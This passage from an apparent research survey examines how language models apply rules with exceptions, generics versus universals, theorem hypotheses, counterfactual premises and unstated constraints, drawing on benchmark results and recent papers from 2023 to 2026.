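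"Water boils at 90 °C" is such a claim. The researcher would fit a probe on simple statements without context and score this sentence after a prompt about a pot at sea level. She would then change the prompt in three ways and see whether the score rises. The prediction depends on what the probe reads:

| Change to the prompt | Truth | General plausibility | Likelihood in this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
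| The pot is in a hut at 3,000 metres | Rises | No change | Rises |
| The speaker believes water boils at 90 °C everywhere | No change | No change | Rises |
| A scoring rule rewards wrong answers | No change | No change | Rises |

Only a signal for truth would rise in the hut and nowhere else. If the signal also rose for the mistaken speaker but not for the scoring rule, the probe would be measuring what is true for the speaker, as the reversals in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations suggest. For "Water boils at 100 °C", the signal should fall in the hut. The test would need hundreds of claims. Facts that depend on the year would be a safer start than boiling points, because models can already select many of them by date. A model that can't work out the boiling point at altitude would fail in the hut regardless of what its probe measures.

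A stable truth signal would support only half of the first explanation. The researcher would also have to find a second signal that follows the speaker's belief, and patch it from one prompt into another. If the model separates the frame from the facts, the patch should change what the model says in character but not its answers when the user asks it to drop the role.

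## How models apply rules that have exceptions

A cat that isn't cute refutes "all cats are cute" but not "cats are cute". A reasoner who confuses these claims will either ignore the first exception or wrongly give up a rule that still holds for most cats. Researchers disagree about how far language models confuse them. The simplest test is to state the rule in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to recall it, and ask what follows.

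### Twenty patterns of inference

An inference is defeasible if it is reasonable but can be withdrawn when an exception turns up, as in Reiter's default logic. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of defeasible inference that logicians have studied. In the simplest, the premises are that birds fly and Tweety is a bird, and the conclusion is that Tweety flies. In another, the premises add that Tweety doesn't fly, which blocks the conclusion. If Tweety is a penguin and penguins don't fly, the more specific rule applies, so Tweety doesn't fly. If Quakers are pacifists, Republicans aren't, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, nothing follows about whether he is a pacifist.

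The researchers wrote one example of each pattern by hand and used Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, to help produce 19 more, which they checked and corrected. The models could answer only "yes" or "no". A second set of questions replaced familiar animals with invented ones ("Zarpies live in the ocean"), so that knowledge of real animals couldn't help. Models that often said "yes" to a pattern with familiar subjects also tended to do so with invented ones. The correlation averaged 0.95, but only about 0.72 when the questions were resampled. The form of an argument therefore seems to have mattered more than its subject.

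On the 15 patterns that logicians hardly dispute, Claude 3 Opus scored highest at 96.5 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.0, GPT-4 scored 93.5, and Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, scored 92.7. Seven models scored close to 50 per cent, and three versions of Code Llama scored below 25.

A model that answered "yes" to every question would score about 80 per cent, because "yes" is the right answer for 12 of the 15 patterns. Kirkpatrick and Sterken give 50 per cent as the score for guessing, which makes some of these results look better than they are. Phi-2 and two Llama 2 models scored between 78 and 80 per cent, and they may have done little more than answer "yes" each time. The best models scored 96 per cent, so they must also have answered "no" to most of the questions that called for it.

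### Three questions about one cat

Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked matched questions about eight of the patterns to find out whether models distinguish generics from universal claims. Two of the questions are about whether a conclusion follows deductively, which means that it must be true if the premises are. "All cats are cute" guarantees that Chuck the cat is cute, but "cats are cute" doesn't, because Chuck may be an exception. The table shows the average scores of the 28 models on the simplest pattern. The last column shows how often the models said "yes", which follows from the scores.

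| Premises | Question | Right answer | Mean score | Said "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are cute. Chuck is a cat. | Can we defeasibly infer that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Cats are cute. Chuck is a cat. | Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | No | 25.1% | 74.9% |
| All cats are cute. Chuck is a cat. | Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 74.8% | 74.8% |

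Kirkpatrick and Sterken offer two explanations for the low score on the second question. The models may not distinguish defeasible from deductive inference, or they may read "cats are cute" as "all cats are cute". They also mention that models may default to "yes" on some patterns, including this one. It is hard to choose between these explanations because each predicts the result in the last column, where the models on average answered all three questions in almost the same way.

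The correlations between scores don't settle the matter either. Models that did well on the first question tended to do badly on the second, with a correlation of −0.68, which Kirkpatrick and Sterken take as a sign of confusion. But differences in how readily models answer "yes" would also produce a negative correlation, since "yes" is right for the first question and wrong for the second. When the premises add that Chuck is not cute, "no" is right for both questions and the correlation becomes +0.90, as one would expect if the models differed mainly in their readiness to answer "yes".

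A bias toward "yes" can't fully explain the results, though, because the models rejected the defeasible inference 87 per cent of the time when the premises denied the conclusion. They also responded to exceptions that should have made no difference. If dogs have tails, David and Chuck are dogs, and Chuck has no tail, it is still reasonable to infer that David has a tail. But only 59.2 per cent of answers to questions like this were "yes", compared with 80.5 per cent when the premises mentioned no exception. Adding an irrelevant fact or an irrelevant rule lowered the figure much less, to 75.8 and 73.0 per cent respectively.

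This drop is better evidence that models confuse generics with universals than the low score on the second question. Chuck is a counterexample to "all dogs have tails", so a model that reads the generic as a universal no longer has that reason to think David has a tail. The comparison is imperfect because the questions with an exception were also longer and contained a negation. Most answers were still "yes", so at most some of the models made this mistake some of the time.

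It is also unclear how well people would have done. Kirkpatrick and Sterken scored the models against experts' judgments, and they cite experiments in which ordinary people disagreed with those judgments. Few people outside philosophy use the word "defeasibly", and small changes in wording affected the models' answers. When Kirkpatrick and Sterken rephrased one pattern in several ways, the correlation between the models' answers to the original and to each new version ranged from about zero to 0.99.

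### Why reasoning step by step lowered scores

Asking models to write out their reasoning before answering often lowered their scores here, though it usually helps with mathematics. Of the 18 models that had scored above 75 per cent, 14 did worse, and the 18 lost an average of 11.1 points. GPT-4 lost 12.6 points and two Llama 2 models lost 41. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score hardly changed, and one version of GPT-4o gained 17.4 points.

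Kirkpatrick and Sterken read through wrong answers from three of the models. In one example, the premises were that hummingbirds drink nectar, Frank and Henry are hummingbirds, Frank doesn't drink nectar, and Henry is quick. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote that Henry probably does drink nectar, but answered "no" because the inference was defeasible and so might be false, although a good defeasible inference doesn't have to be a proof. Other answers treated an exception as a counterexample, or depended on whether a rule held often enough to count.

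They suggest that the models either overthink, as people sometimes do when asked to explain a quick judgment, or never had a firm grasp of the concepts. The high proportion of questions whose right answer is "yes" may also have contributed. A model that says "yes" by habit scores about 80 per cent, and any reasoning that makes it more cautious will lower its score, even if that reasoning is no worse than the habit.

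A model can also misread the premises and still answer correctly. GPT-4 was told that snerfs are happy and quandles are not, then asked whether snerfs who are quandles are happy. It took the premises to mean that all snerfs are happy and no quandles are, found a contradiction, and answered "no", which is the right answer. Kirkpatrick and Sterken rightly list this as an example of treating generics as universals.

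### Newer models and new exceptions

All 28 models date from 2024 or earlier. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested nine newer or comparable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, in conversations where facts arrive one at a time. For example, a prompt might state that red objects are generally cubic and that an object with an invented name, the Atool, is red. The model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether this information supports the claim that the Atool is cubic. The next message states that the Atool is an exception to the rule, and the model answers again. The rules contain the word "generally", and the instructions explain that rules hold unless specific information contradicts them, so they are hard to mistake for universal claims.

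The 900 conversations covered two kinds of reasoning. In default reasoning, one rule leads to another in a chain. In inheritance reasoning, a category passes its properties down to its subcategories unless something blocks them, as penguins would inherit flight from birds if nobody had noted the exception. Sadhu and colleagues looked at the moments when a model had just answered "yes" and then received either a fact that confirmed the conclusion or one that defeated it. This table shows how often five of the ten model settings then gave the right answer:

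| Model | Default, confirmed | Default, defeated | Inheritance, confirmed | Inheritance, defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 95.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 93.5% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 97.6% | 30.7% | 91.8% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.3% | 90.8% |

GPT-5.1 almost never gave the right answer after an exception in default reasoning, but it usually did in inheritance reasoning, where the rules form a tree of categories. When a new fact concerned a different branch of the tree, GPT-5.1 wrongly changed its answer about 1 per cent of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so about a third of the time. So GPT-5.1 can keep track of which cases an exception covers, at least when the rules are organised this way.

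Sadhu and colleagues call the pattern confirmation bias, after the human tendency to accept evidence for existing beliefs and resist evidence against them. The term may not fit every model in the table. In default reasoning, GPT-5-mini gave the wrong answer after four out of five defeating facts. But when the right answer had changed by the end of a series of updates, it finished with its original answer only 2 per cent of the time. It may often have dropped "yes" and then chosen wrongly between "no" and "unknown", which would be a different and less serious mistake. GPT-5.1 finished with its original answer in 43 per cent of such cases, so resistance to new evidence is a more plausible explanation for its errors.

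In default reasoning, the models also had to say whether each new fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or made no difference. GPT-5-mini labelled 95 per cent of the defeating facts as weakening, although it rarely gave the right verdict on the conclusion. This is only weak evidence that the model understood the exception and failed to act on it, because the labels may depend on the order of the questions. The model was asked for its verdict first, and when Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order for six other models, most became much worse at the labels. Gemma 4 31B fell from 97 to 26 per cent. Even so, the difference between confirming and defeating facts grew after the reversal in five of the six models and stayed about the same in the sixth.

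Reasoning before answering almost eliminated this difference in Qwen3-32B. It raised the score after defeating facts from 31 to 87 per cent and lowered the score after confirming facts by about 10 points. This looks like the opposite of what Kirkpatrick and Sterken found, but the two experiments differ in ways that could explain it. Qwen3's developers had trained it to reason at length, whereas most of the older models reasoned only because they were prompted to. DERELAB also requires keeping careful track of information more than understanding the word "defeasibly", and written reasoning is well suited to that. However, GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, and it did badly.

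GPT-5.1 answered without extended reasoning, and every model had to answer in a single word. The result is therefore a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do with extended reasoning. It is more relevant to quick replies, where a model might state a rule and then fail to withdraw it when the user mentions an exception.

### "All bears", "bears" and "some bears"

In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) measured how probable "yes" was relative to "no", because yes-or-no scores can't show whether a model treats a generic as slightly weaker than a universal claim. They adapted a 2002 experiment in which the psychologist Susan Gelman and colleagues told people that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" had an unfamiliar property, then asked whether a particular bear had it. Adults and children as young as four were most willing to extend the property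 to that bear after "all", less willing after the generic, and least willing after "some".

The original experiment used pictures, so Padmanabhan and colleagues chose vision-language models. The models first had to identify objects in photographs and answer simple questions about "all" and "some". Only two of the ten models, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, did both reliably. Many of the others were biased toward "no". When told that there were 20 blocks on a table and that 20 of them were red, they denied that all the blocks were red. So a model's preference for one answer can depend on the kind of question, and researchers can't correct for it by assuming that models always lean toward "yes".

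The two remaining models then received premises such as "bears have the T9 hormone", with invented properties they couldn't have read about. Like people, both were most likely to answer "yes" after "all", less likely after the generic and least likely after "some", whether the question referred to a bear in a picture or to "my bear". A general bias toward "yes" can't explain this order, because it would raise the probability after all three premises. So at least these two models don't treat generics as universal claims. They were also less willing to extend a generic about objects than one about animals, which fits the fact that people mostly use generics for animals.

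The activations of the 8-billion-parameter model suggest that it sorts such sentences by meaning. In the middle layers, sentences with "every" lay close to sentences with "all", "certain bears" lay close to "some bears", and "a bear" lay close to "bears". If the model had sorted them only by wording, the six types would have formed six separate groups. Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't intervene on these activations, so they can't say whether the grouping affects the answers.

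The experiment also contained no exceptions, so it did not test whether a model that ranks the three premises correctly would still accept "bears are daxable" after being given a bear that isn't. The ranking does show that, for these models, a generic is weaker evidence than an "all" statement that a new case will have the property. That difference matters in practice, for instance when a summary turns a finding about some patients into a generic claim about patients.

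### Theorems outside their hypotheses

Mathematicians avoid the problem of open-ended exceptions by stating the conditions under which a theorem holds. The extreme value theorem, for example, guarantees that a continuous function on a closed and bounded interval has a largest value there. The function 1/x is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, excluding 0, but that interval isn't closed, and 1/x grows without limit as x approaches 0. Because the theorem's conditions are explicit, a model that applies it to this function has clearly made a mistake about scope.

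*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) found mistakes of this kind in failed proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier Google model. The model made eight attempts at three problems from First Proof, a collection of ten problems that arose in mathematicians' research, and all eight failed. Every proof relied on at least one important claim that the model neither proved nor supported with a source.

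Three of the proofs applied established results where their hypotheses didn't hold. One used an integral formula on an integral with an extra factor that the formula doesn't cover, even though that factor was the point of the question. Two others applied classical results in algebraic topology to a more general setting, where they would first have to be proved again. A fourth proof manipulated a random field as if ordinary algebra applied to it, which isn't true in three dimensions without further corrections. A fifth described the equivalence of two probability measures as a "fundamental result", but the equivalence fails in three dimensions, which the question was about, and holds only in two.

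Such errors are hard to catch automatically. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee wrote a program that searched the proofs for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", and had a second model judge the sentences it found. This method missed the errors in all of the first four proofs described above, because a misapplied theorem can look just like a properly applied one. Finding the mistake requires comparing the theorem's hypotheses with the problem.

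Eight proofs from one model are too few to estimate how common the error is, and only one person checked them for mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also well behind the best models of the time. First Proof had tested stronger ones, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, which also failed on nearly all the questions, though more often by inventing sources.

A model could misapply a theorem because it fails to recall the hypotheses or because it doesn't check them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, largely ruled out the first explanation. They gave 24 models problems in abstract logic that required no mathematical knowledge, along with a short description of the proof language. Models often wrote proofs containing a faulty step that they rejected when given that step on its own. This suggests they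 could apply the rule but didn't do so reliably within a longer argument.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Later in 2026, AI produced proofs far beyond anything in First Proof. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers had been open since 1859. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

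Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the system, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. To use the extreme value theorem, for example, a user must prove that the function is continuous and that the interval is closed and bounded. No such proof exists for the interval without 0, so Lean would reject the step. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that dozens of people had compiled the code and that several independent checkers had accepted it. Two more programs confirmed that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement. The proof therefore never applies a theorem whose hypotheses are not met.

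So the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash don't show a limit on what AI can do with theorems. But the two cases differ in more than model strength. Gemini had one attempt at each proof and no way to find out that a step was wrong. Alpöge guided Claude for months, according to a *Quanta* article summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), and Lean could reject any step that failed. The finished code doesn't show how many misapplied theorems Lean caught.

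Lean is a separate mechanism for checking conditions, much like the logic engines that some researchers attach to language models. It provides a guarantee here because a theorem has a finite list of hypotheses. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), from Computational Complexity, describes how OpenAI also gave its September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem a complete formulation in Lean. Lean doesn't find the proofs, so a person or program has to choose a theorem whose hypotheses hold and prove that they do. In Alpöge's case, Claude presumably did much of that work.

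Other results depended less on expert guidance. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. These results suggest that a model can find and fix violations of a hypothesis in its own drafts without an expert pointing them out. They don't show that the first draft respects every hypothesis, because a single prompt can start a long process in which the model drafts, tests and corrects its work. Models can also help check other people's work. When a mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, readers using AI found problems in it within hours.

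### From given rules to remembered ones

When a prompt contains a rule and its exceptions, the model only has to apply them. But if someone asks how long to boil potatoes in a hut at 3,000 metres, without mentioning air pressure, the model has to recall that the boiling point depends on pressure, notice that the altitude makes this relevant, and adjust its answer. Suppose it recalls the condition 90 per cent of the time, notices its relevance in 60 per cent of those cases, and applies it correctly in 95 per cent of the cases where it notices. It would score 95 per cent on a test that supplies the rule and the relevant fact, but only 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.95, or about 51 per cent, on questions like the potato one.

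Experiments with invented words measure only the last of these steps, because they are designed to keep models from relying on memory. Their results are still relevant to remembered rules. Sadhu and colleagues repeated part of their test with real objects instead of invented ones, and the change made no consistent difference to default reasoning in seven models. If models apply rules about equally well whatever the subject, a model that handles exceptions to rules about zarpies should also be able to handle exceptions to a rule it remembers, as long as it recalls those exceptions and notices that they matter.

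A model's failure to apply rules it is given is also only limited evidence that it will fail on rules it remembers. A model that can't work out what follows from "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly" may still answer correctly that penguins don't fly, because its training text says so many times. It can rely on memory only for exceptions that are common in that text. For rarer ones, it would probably have to reason from the general rule.

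The theorems fall between these two cases. Their hypotheses are in textbooks and papers, but the prompt contained only the problem, so Gemini 2.5 Flash had to recall them. A researcher could identify which step failed by asking the model to state a theorem's hypotheses before each use and say whether the problem meets them. If the errors mostly disappeared, the model had known the conditions but not checked them, as the results of Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest. If the errors remained, the researcher could put the correct hypotheses in the prompt. Any errors that this removed would have come from faulty recall, and the rest from failing to apply conditions stated in the prompt.

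## What happens when a prompt changes the conditions

A prompt can leave a claim to the model's memory and change one of the conditions the claim depends on. Suppose a user asks at what temperature water would boil if the air pressure at sea level were halved. The Clausius–Clapeyron relation gives

1/T₂ = 1/373.15 + (8.314/40,700) × ln 2 ≈ 0.002821

so T₂ is about 354 K, or 81 °C. If the user asks instead what would happen if the kettle were red, the answer is still 100 °C.

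A model fails to revise if it answers "100 °C" for the halved pressure. It revises too much if it gives a new boiling point for the red kettle or changes facts that don't depend on pressure, such as water's chemical formula. On the invariance account, a claim's scope is the range of changes under which it stays true, so a pair of prompts like this directly tests whether a model has the scope right.

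Both prompts are necessary because a model could pass the first by changing its answer after every "if", or the second by ignoring every "if". Either model would score 50 per cent on an equal mix of the two.

### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) took 11 tasks that models did well and changed a condition that is usually left unstated. For example, people normally add in base 10, where 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, where a column carries as soon as it reaches nine, the answer is 100. In other tasks, the knights and bishops swapped places on a chessboard, or a programming language counted from 1 instead of from 0, as in Python. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM-2 and an early version of Claude usually beat chance under the new rules, but they did much worse than under the old ones. Some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

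A model might do badly because it has overlooked the new rule. To check this, Wu and colleagues also asked easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually got these right, so it could use the rule but didn't apply it throughout the task. For example, when they told it to draw a house upside down with a line at the top of the picture, it flipped the line but drew the house upright.

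Models did better under common alternative conditions than rare ones. They added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. This is consistent with models learning conditions from text. Some of the changed tasks may be harder in themselves, so it is unclear how much of the overall drop came from failing to adjust to the new conditions. Sixteen worked examples narrowed the gap between addition in base 10 and in other bases but did not close it.

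### Premises that contradict what a model knows

In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) changed facts instead of rules. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, logic problems with premises such as "all cats are Siamese" and told them to reason only from the premises. On average, the models got 72 per cent right when the conclusion agreed with what they knew and 58 per cent when it didn't. Longer chains of reasoning hardly affected this gap. It depended more on the form of the argument, and was almost zero for "if A then B; A; so B" but about 32 points for "A or B; not A; so B".

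The average gap halved to 7 points when models were asked first whether the conclusion was believable and then, in a separate turn, whether it followed. Combining the two questions in one prompt gave no improvement. Joishy and colleagues conclude that the models can do the logic but have trouble setting their beliefs aside. Labelling a claim as contrary to fact also helps, which fits the finding that internal truth signals shift less when a story is openly fictional.

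These problems supply all the premises, so a model could solve them without using its own knowledge. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, wanted models to combine the two. If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? The model has to give up one fact, that Paris is in France, and keep another, that the tower is in Paris. They tested GPT-4o and the reasoning version of GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing would score 50 per cent:

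| Premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a known fact | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds a new fact | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts a known fact | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | About 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

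So these models often failed to revise and seldom revised too much. The third row probably exaggerates the problem, though. Someone who accepts that rain makes deserts expand may still think that too much rain drowns cacti. The standard prompt also invited the models to "extrapolate beyond the given context", so a model that drew on its other knowledge of rain was arguably following instructions.

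Training can produce the opposite error. Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on facts about invented entities, then fine-tuned them on counterfactual questions, a third of which had irrelevant premises. The models soon learned to repeat whatever entity the premise mentioned. This gave the right answer when the premise supplied it, but the models never did well when the premise was irrelevant. When the researchers mixed the same kind of questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100 per cent on both relevant and irrelevant premises. A transformer can therefore learn when a premise matters, but narrow fine-tuning may teach it to repeat the premise regardless.

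Models also fail to revise in advanced physics. According to *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026), models working on research-level problems often silently change the given quantities or add assumptions until the problem fits a familiar pattern. The paper proposes scoring the model's description of the problem separately from its solution during training, so that a model loses reward for changing the premises even if its later calculations are sound.

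### Three steps, and the one that fails

A question about what would have happened in a particular case can require more than changing a condition. Suppose a pot of plain water boiled at 90 °C, and someone asks at what temperature it would have boiled with 58 grams of salt per kilogram. The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides such reasoning into three steps:

1. Infer the background (abduction). Water that boils at 90 °C is under a pressure of about 70 kPa.
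2. Change the condition (intervention). Add the salt and keep the pressure at 70 kPa.
3. Predict. The salt raises the boiling point by about 1 °C, to 91 °C.

A model that skips the first step will answer "101 °C". This step is especially relevant to scope because it requires the model to infer an unstated condition from its effects.

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Executable Counterfactuals* that many earlier tests leave out the first step. In Wu and colleagues' addition task, the prompt states the base, so the model has nothing to infer. To isolate the step, Vashishtha's team wrote questions in pairs. In one question, Ravi orders six lunch trays at $68 each, with 14 per cent off the food and an unknown service fee per tray, and pays $353.88. The model has to work out how much 11 trays would have cost. The food for six comes to $350.88 after the discount, which leaves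 $3 in fees, or 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays would have cost $643.28 plus $5.50, or $648.78. The easier version of the question states the fee, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

GPT-4o solved 93 per cent of the easier word problems and 69 per cent of those with a hidden quantity. For Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 95 and 82 per cent. Most of the experiments used short programs instead, in which the model saw the output for one input and had to work out the output for another, without knowing the value of a hidden number. These are the shares of questions that three models got exactly right:

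| Model | Simple branches | Longer branches | Loops | Three hidden numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 32.9% | 4.4% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6% | 59.0% | 46.9% | 58.8% |
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 90.2% | 74.4% | 42.3% |

Vashishtha and colleagues write that reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect when they were given the hidden number and scored less than half when they weren't. Their results support the lower figure only for programs with three hidden numbers. On the other programs, o4-mini got 74 to 90 per cent right. Part of the remaining gap may come from the scoring, because several hidden values could fit the same output and a model had to list every possible answer.

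The models' written reasoning suggests that they usually go wrong at the first step. Some picked a value for the hidden number, such as 3, and carried on as if the program had used it. When another model graded the plans and the calculations separately, larger Qwen models calculated better than smaller ones but didn't plan better. Vashishtha and colleagues also count trying every possible value as a failure. That seems too strict, since it is a sensible method for a model that can run code, though the models in this test could not.

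How much targeted training helped depended on the method. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a stronger model's solutions raised its score on simple branches from 14 to 59 per cent, but its score on loops, which it hadn't practised, fell from 3 to 2 per cent. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers, raised those scores to 68 and 8 per cent. It also improved the model's answers to the word problems, although the model had practised only on programs. The loop score was still poor, but judging by the graders' ratings, many of the remaining mistakes were probably in the calculations.

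### Evidence that the first step is learnable

The strongest results on abduction come from a much simpler setting. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small networks on sequences of number pairs that followed the rule

y = βx + u

where β stayed the same within a sequence and u was different for each pair. The network then had to say what y would have been for one of the pairs if x had been x′. The background, u, has to stay as it was, so the answer is

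y′ = βx′ + u = y + β(x′ − x)

If β is 2 and the pair is (3, 7), then u is 1, and changing x to 5 gives 11. On new sequences, a transformer with GPT-2's architecture came close to the lowest possible error when given enough pairs. A version without attention did no better than always guessing the average. Deeper networks did better than shallow ones, and more varied training data also reduced the error, even on sequences drawn from a different distribution.

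The experiment is evidence that a transformer doesn't need a separate mechanism to infer a hidden condition and hold it fixed. It doesn't show that chatbots learn this skill from ordinary text, because these networks were trained only on this task and a marker identified which pair the question was about. Yamin and colleagues' small models also suggest that no separate mechanism is needed, since they learned to use premises selectively when their original training included counterfactual questions.

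Another approach is to have a model check its own revisions. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a model answer a question, change a condition and answer again, then change the condition back and answer a third time. The first and third answers should agree. Small open models solved reasoning problems more accurately when the researchers resampled until those two answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. However, a model that ignored both changes would also pass. For example, it could give the boiling point of water as 100 °C at normal pressure, at half pressure and at normal pressure again.

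### How newer models score

By 2026, leading models did well on counterfactual questions with short answers. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave six of these models two existing tests of such questions: IfQA, which asks factual questions with a counterfactual premise, and CounterBench, which asks formal questions about causes. They also wrote a harder test, WhatIfBench, with 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted.

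| Model | IfQA | CounterBench | WhatIfBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.6% | 83.6% | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.9% | 80.0% | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 78.3% | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.4% | 85.7% | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 93.0% | 76.7% | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 89.7% | 80.0% | 52.0 |

Open-ended questions have no single right answer, so GPT-5.4 graded the explanations. It broke each explanation into claims and the causal links between them. Half of the score was the share of links that the explanation's wording clearly supported. The other half was based on a list of requirements for each question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms.

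The most common fault in explanations that scored below 60 was a missing step between cause and effect, which occurred in 49 to 70 per cent of them, depending on the model. Departures from the premise, such as returning to real-world assumptions, occurred in 14.5 per cent of GPT-5.5's weak explanations and 30 to 39 per cent of the other models'. Failing to revise assumptions is therefore still a problem when models have to follow consequences over many steps, though less so for the best model.

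The first half of the score rewards explicit writing, whether or not the causal claims are true, and the grader was told to choose the lower mark when in doubt, so GPT-5.5's score of 65 does not mean that it was right 65 per cent of the time. Qwen3-4B, a tiny model by current standards, scored 41, only 11 points below GLM-5.1. The ranking is more trustworthy than the scores themselves, because Claude Sonnet 5, a grader from a different company, put the six models in the same order. Developers have released stronger models since, so the scores may already understate what current models can do.

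WhatIfBench also tests only one of the two errors well. Wang and colleagues kept only questions whose premise has substantial consequences, so none is like the red kettle example. A model that changed too much about the world could lose marks for implausible links, but no question tests whether it leaves everything else unchanged when it should.

### When nobody mentions the condition

The phrase "if the air pressure were halved" identifies the changed condition and suggests that it matters. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model would have noticed the condition unprompted, which it must do to answer the question about potatoes in a mountain hut.

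A model can fail to use a condition stated in the prompt if nothing draws attention to it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested four models on 500 everyday choices in which a stated constraint decided the answer. The error rates were 3.6 per cent for Gemini, 8.8 for GPT, 16.2 for Claude and 36.4 for DeepSeek. The models sometimes followed a familiar association instead of the constraint.

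The test is more demanding when the prompt leaves the constraint unstated. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most answered "walk", although the car has to be there. But a model can get such questions right by habitually choosing the cautious option, so Li and colleagues paired each question with one in which the constraint didn't apply. All ten models did worse when they had to get both right, and their ranking changed. As with the kettle, they missed some constraints that applied and acted on others that didn't, though these prompts contained no "if".

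Revising too much may be the more common error among the stronger models. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) cites a test in which 12 of 14 models did worse when the constraint was removed, by up to 39 points. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to answer as if an absent constraint applied, while two open models from OpenAI tended to ignore constraints that did apply. Asking models to list preconditions before answering made them mention prerequisites more often, which helped when a constraint applied but hurt when it didn't. A general instruction to think about conditions can therefore reduce one error while increasing the other.

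Agents can act in an environment as well as answer questions, so they can look for conditions themselves. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks with unstated requirements that an agent could discover by exploring. The best model met them in 48.3 per cent of the tasks. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann and Smith, 2026) changed the laws of motion in 22 simulated worlds without telling the agent how. The agent had to design experiments, observe the results and write down the new law.

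A similar design could test scope directly. A researcher could put an agent in a simulated kitchen with a barometer, a thermometer and a kettle and ask it to plan a meal without mentioning altitude. The barometer would read 101 kPa in some runs and 70 kPa in others, and the kettle's colour would vary independently. An agent that tracks the scope of "water boils at 100 °C" should check the barometer or the thermometer before relying on the figure, lengthen the cooking time only when the pressure is low, and ignore the colour.

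## Whether hedges and summaries preserve scope

Readers usually see only what a model writes, so they miss any condition that the model used but left out. For example, a cook in a mountain hut could read the barometer, boil potatoes for longer and write down the recipe without mentioning air pressure. Anyone who followed it in Amsterdam would overcook the potatoes. Most research on this problem looks at either hedges, such as "probably", or the qualifiers that summaries keep and drop.

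### Comparing hedges with repeated answers

Suppose someone asks a model ten times who directed an obscure film, and six of the answers agree. A faithful hedge would express about that much confidence. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use a measure of this from earlier work by Gal Yona and colleagues. For each assertion a, the confidence C(a) is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict it, here 0.6. The decisiveness D(a) is how certain the wording sounds, based on studies of how people read such words. "Likely" covers 0.55 to 0.70, for example, and "certain" covers everything above 0.90. The faithfulness of a response is

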